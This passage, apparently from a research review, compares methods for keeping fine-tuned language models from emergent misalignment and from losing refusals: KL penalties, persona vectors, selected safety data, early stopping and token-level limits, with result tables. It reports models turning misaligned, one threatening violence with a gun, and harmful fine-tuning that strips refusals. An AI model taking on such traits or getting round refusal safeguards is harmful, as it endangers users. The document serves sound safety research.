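The remaining methods do not limit the size of the change. Persona-vector steering adds a direction associated with an "evil" character to the model's internal state during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. Inoculation prompting has a similar aim but uses a written instruction to be malicious. Interleaving, which resembles replay in continual learning, mixes in good answers to harmless requests, here equal to 5% of the customer's data.

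To measure general misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues asked the model each of the eight original questions in three formats. A small judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also measured how often the model gave bad answers to new questions in the field it was trained on, to gauge whether it could still learn the behavior in its training data.

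The table gives results in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. The four middle columns show general misalignment after training on each dataset, and the last two show averages across the datasets.

| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Bad answers in the trained field | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
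| No protection | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Hidden-state penalty | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random safety data | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected safety data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

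The KL penalty cut general misalignment from 25.29% to 2.21% after legal training and from 19.75% to 1.58% after medical training. On the larger model, it cut misalignment from 40.83% to 5.83% after legal training and from 35.42% to 2.50% after medical training. This is the best evidence that an ordinary step-size limit can reduce a harm outside the training data.

The penalty reduced general misalignment partly because the model learned less of the bad advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because a weaker penalty of 0.03 cut general misalignment after medical training by about half, to 10.25%, while the rate of bad medical answers stayed at about 52%. A penalty of 0.3 eliminated general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical answers only 6.6% of the time, so it had hardly learned the task.

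The penalty on hidden states barely helped, even when its weight was raised a hundredfold. The model learned the bad advice as thoroughly as it did without any protection. The penalty was probably too weak to restrain the model, so I would not count this as evidence against hidden-state limits in general. A penalty on the last hidden state did preserve refusals in experiments by Alssum and colleagues.

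Each figure comes from a single run, and Kaczér and colleagues chose the penalty weight after seeing how different weights performed on the same questions. Their table of penalty weights also lists the legal result as 2.96% instead of 2.21%. The small judge is less of a concern because the methods kept their ranking when GPT-4o re-judged some of the answers. More seriously, the protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that general misalignment returns after very little further training without the penalty.

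The same earlier work found that a model needs a smaller change in its weights to become generally misaligned than to give bad advice in only one field. If so, limiting the length of the weight change could make general misalignment more likely, because it fits within the limit more easily than the narrow behavior does.

### What the penalty prevents the model from learning

A KL penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems in which the operators had new meanings. With plus and times exchanged, for example, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0% to 1%, the same as before fine-tuning.

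The penalty did no such damage on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got none of these right, while ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6% and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6%. A plausible reason for the difference between the two tasks is that the original model assigns nearly all its probability to the usual meaning of a plus sign, so contradicting that meaning produces a large KL divergence, whereas its probabilities for the Faroese answers were less concentrated.

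Even so, the complete failure on arithmetic is surprising. If the training error and the penalty are averages over the same tokens, a weight of 0.1 makes the penalty for adopting a very unlikely answer only about a tenth of the reduction in error. The penalty may have been stronger in practice than its nominal weight implies, in which case 0.1 would be a poor guide for a company using different software.

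In a small reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, scores fell steadily as the penalty's weight increased. Without a penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7%. It reached 87.7% with a weight of 0.1 and 78.3% with 0.3, but with a weight of 1.0 it ended at 61.3%, below its starting point. With persona-vector steering at the strength used in the main experiments, it scored 38.3%.

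*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a related setting, where a model picks up another model's traits by training on its outputs. After ordinary training, the model gave misaligned answers 29.6% of the time. A KL penalty with a weight of 2 reduced this to 9.9% and lowered task accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. A weight of 5 reduced it to 3.6% and lowered accuracy by 12.3 points.

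The same paper tried a narrower limit, which penalizes movement along a direction associated with the trait only when that movement leaves a permitted range. This reduced the misaligned rate to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, although the rate varied considerably between runs. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) similarly penalizes changes to internal features linked to emergent misalignment, but only when training strengthens them beyond their original levels. Misalignment can still return if training continues for long enough, so penalizing the known features does not prevent every way a model can become misaligned.

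Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall balance by adding selected harmless examples to the training data. They scored candidate examples by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predicted the answers than the aligned model did, and kept those with the largest relative gap. They also removed refusals, which had made the trained model's answers less coherent. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had been trained on the dataset under test. Adding 5% of such examples reduced general misalignment about as much as the KL penalty did, and the model still learned both the bad advice and the redefined operators.

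On the 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage was less clear. With 5% selected data, general misalignment after medical training was 7.9%, compared with 2.5% with the KL penalty. The rate fell to 0.4% only with 50% extra data. On both models, the selected data also led to far more incoherent answers than the penalty did, and the scoring rule does not count incoherent answers as misaligned.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

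Making fewer updates also limits total movement. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on insecure and secure code, nearly always with two random seeds, and saved checkpoints along the way.

Schreiber and Goldstein had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly lower than its secure one.

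Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard with both seeds. Three others met it with one seed. Misalignment was more severe in larger models, but with so few clear cases the role of size is uncertain.

In the seven affected runs, the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, on average, the model had completed 93% of its task learning by the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure versions did not differ significantly in misalignment. The figure was at least 90% in five of the seven runs, and 87% and 75% in the others. This may also explain why a weak KL penalty can reduce general misalignment without preventing the model from learning the narrow task, since the penalty restrains the extra movement that comes after the task is learned.

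The company could not have known in advance where to stop. The latest acceptable checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of about 40. For Qwen3-235B trained on the same data, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein found these points by testing the checkpoints for misalignment. The assurance therefore comes largely from this testing, and stopping early is a way to keep a model that has passed.

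A non-significant difference is a weak standard for concluding that a model is not misaligned. At the end of training, Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.99 points with one seed, which narrowly missed significance and so counted as no misalignment, whereas Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 points was significant. Searching backwards through several checkpoints for the first one that passes also makes a pass by chance more likely.

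Some misalignment may be present but hidden at the chosen checkpoint. When Schreiber and Goldstein added instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Early stopping seems to have prevented more misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. Under an instruction to be evil, its early-stopped version was misaligned 45% of the time, closer to the secure version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%.

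A test for one kind of damage can also miss another. Of the 15 code-training runs that lost general alignment or truthfulness, only five lost both. Early stopping usually preserved truthfulness as well, but in two runs it declined before the model had learned 6% of the task.

OpenAI does not give customers intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered its learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment, reducing the gap between the insecure and secure versions from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale, and kept 97.7% of task performance. However, the paper elsewhere reports the original gap as 13.4 percentage points, which would be 1.34 on that scale. If that is the right comparison, the reduction was nearer 58%. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate, so a better setting may exist, but finding it would again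 require testing for misalignment.

Early stopping worked much less well on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became significantly misaligned, and on average the latest acceptable checkpoint came after only 38.6% of the training progress, as measured by the loss. None of these checkpoints reached 90%, and one model had no acceptable checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between the training data and the test, since bad medical advice directly teaches disregard for people's safety.

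Truthfulness was easier to protect. It declined in seven of the 12 medical models, but four of those seven could make at least 90% of their training progress before the decline. The paper reports a success rate of four out of six because it leaves out a model with no acceptable checkpoint.

### Limiting the first few tokens

Models can lose refusals earlier in fine-tuning than they develop emergent misalignment. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless dialogue summaries. The success rate of attacks on the model rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, but only to 25.5% after more than 600. If a company stopped training early enough to avoid emergent misalignment, its model could still lose most of the refusals that longer training would remove.

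Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training has changed the model most. Even the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to only 5.4% of harmful requests when its reply had to begin with "I cannot fulfill". Without that opening, the rate was 68.6%. They therefore limit change most tightly at the start of the answer. For the token at position t, the training loss is

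−(2/βₜ) ln σ(βₜ ln r),

where r is the token's new probability divided by its original one, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and βₜ sets the strength of the limit. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies the token's gradient by

2 / (1 + r^βₜ).

The method sets β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If the third token of an answer has become ten times as likely as it was in the original model, its gradient shrinks to 2% of normal. A token after the fifth with the same ratio keeps 89%. The limit measures change from the original model, but it never fully stops a token from becoming more likely, and it does not reverse the change.

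The next table shows why the position matters. The attack success rate is for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on 100 harmful examples, and the task scores come from separate runs on harmless data. All figures are percentages.

| Strength of the limit | Attacks | Summaries, score | Maths, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| No limit | 88.9 | 51.7 | 41.7 |
| 0.1 on every token | 86.2 | 51.7 | 39.4 |
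| 0.5 on every token | 7.2 | 49.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 on every token | 0.5 | 42.5 | 2.1 |
| Strongest on the first five | 4.6 | 50.1 | 37.4 |

A strong limit on every token protected the model's refusals but ruined its performance in mathematics. Concentrating the limit on the first five tokens protected refusals nearly as well, with much less damage to mathematics.

These runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Like clipping in PPO, the limit has no effect on the first update. Without the gradual start, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. On the harmless summaries, ordinary fine-tuning gave a rate of 23.4%. Adding the gradual start reduced it to 3.8%, adding only the token limit reduced it to 23.1%, and adding both reduced it to 3.2%. For a customer with harmless data, a gradual start may help more than the special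 objective.

Later tests on newer models were less favourable. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks with 10% harmful data. The token limit cut the average share of harmful replies from 70.7% to 25.1%, and average task performance fell only from 78.1% to 76.0%. Their own method, which holds the final hidden state steady on eight stored harmful requests, cut the share to 5.7% with no loss of performance.

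*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* also used 10% harmful data, and found attack success rates of 34.5% to 80% with the token limit, depending on the model and task, compared with 77% to 95% with ordinary fine-tuning. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.0% with the limit, down from 56.6% before training, while ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 81.7%. Llama-3.1-8B learned the same task without difficulty.

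The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. The original test on harmful examples took about 50 updates, Lu and colleagues' test took about 600, and *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* used about 7,500 if each batch of two examples produced one update. If a limit shrinks harmful gradients without stopping them, their effect can build up more over a longer run. The models, data and batch sizes also differed, so training length may not be the reason.

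*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* identifies another weakness in limits computed on harmful training data. The penalty compares the new model's next-token predictions with the reference model's after the same text. If that text already begins a harmful answer, the reference model is less likely to refuse. In a test on news classification, a KL penalty over the full vocabulary left the attack success rate at 73%. Restricting the penalty to safety-related tokens and weighting the most important ones reduced the rate to 51.5%. It fell to 10.5% when the reference also accounted for what the original model would write without seeing the request. An anchored limit can therefore fail even if the reference model normally refuses harmful requests, when training compares the two models on text that makes the reference less likely to refuse.

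None of these token-level tests measured emergent misalignment. Protecting the first five tokens may not prevent it, because the misaligned answers are mostly replies to ordinary questions that a model has no reason to refuse.

### Harm removed and learning kept

To make the methods easier to compare, the next table shows harm and learning as shares of the change that ordinary fine-tuning causes, calculated from the published figures. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, harm is general misalignment averaged over the four datasets, and the learning figures come from separate harmless tasks.

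| Method and test | Added harm removed | Learning kept |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | None on redefined operators, all on Faroese |
| Hidden-state penalty, Qwen2.5-7B | About 0% | Nearly all |
| Selected safety data, Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | Nearly all |
| Early stopping, insecure code | No significant harm left | 93% |
| Early stopping, medical advice | No significant harm left | 39% |
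| Lower learning rate, GPT-4o | 76.5% | 97.7% |
| Token limit, Llama-2, 100 harmful examples | 96% | 73% on maths, 94% on summaries |
| Token limit, Qwen2.5-7B, maths with 10% harmful data | 17% | None |
| Token limit, Llama-3.1-8B, maths with 10% harmful data | 11% | All |

The harms differ from row to row, so the percentages do not rank the methods exactly, but they do show that a limit's effect on learning depends heavily on the task. The same KL penalty did not reduce learning of Faroese but prevented all learning of redefined arithmetic. Early stopping kept most of what a model learned from insecure code but well under half of what it learned from medical advice. A company that accepts data from many customers would have to measure both columns again for each kind of task.
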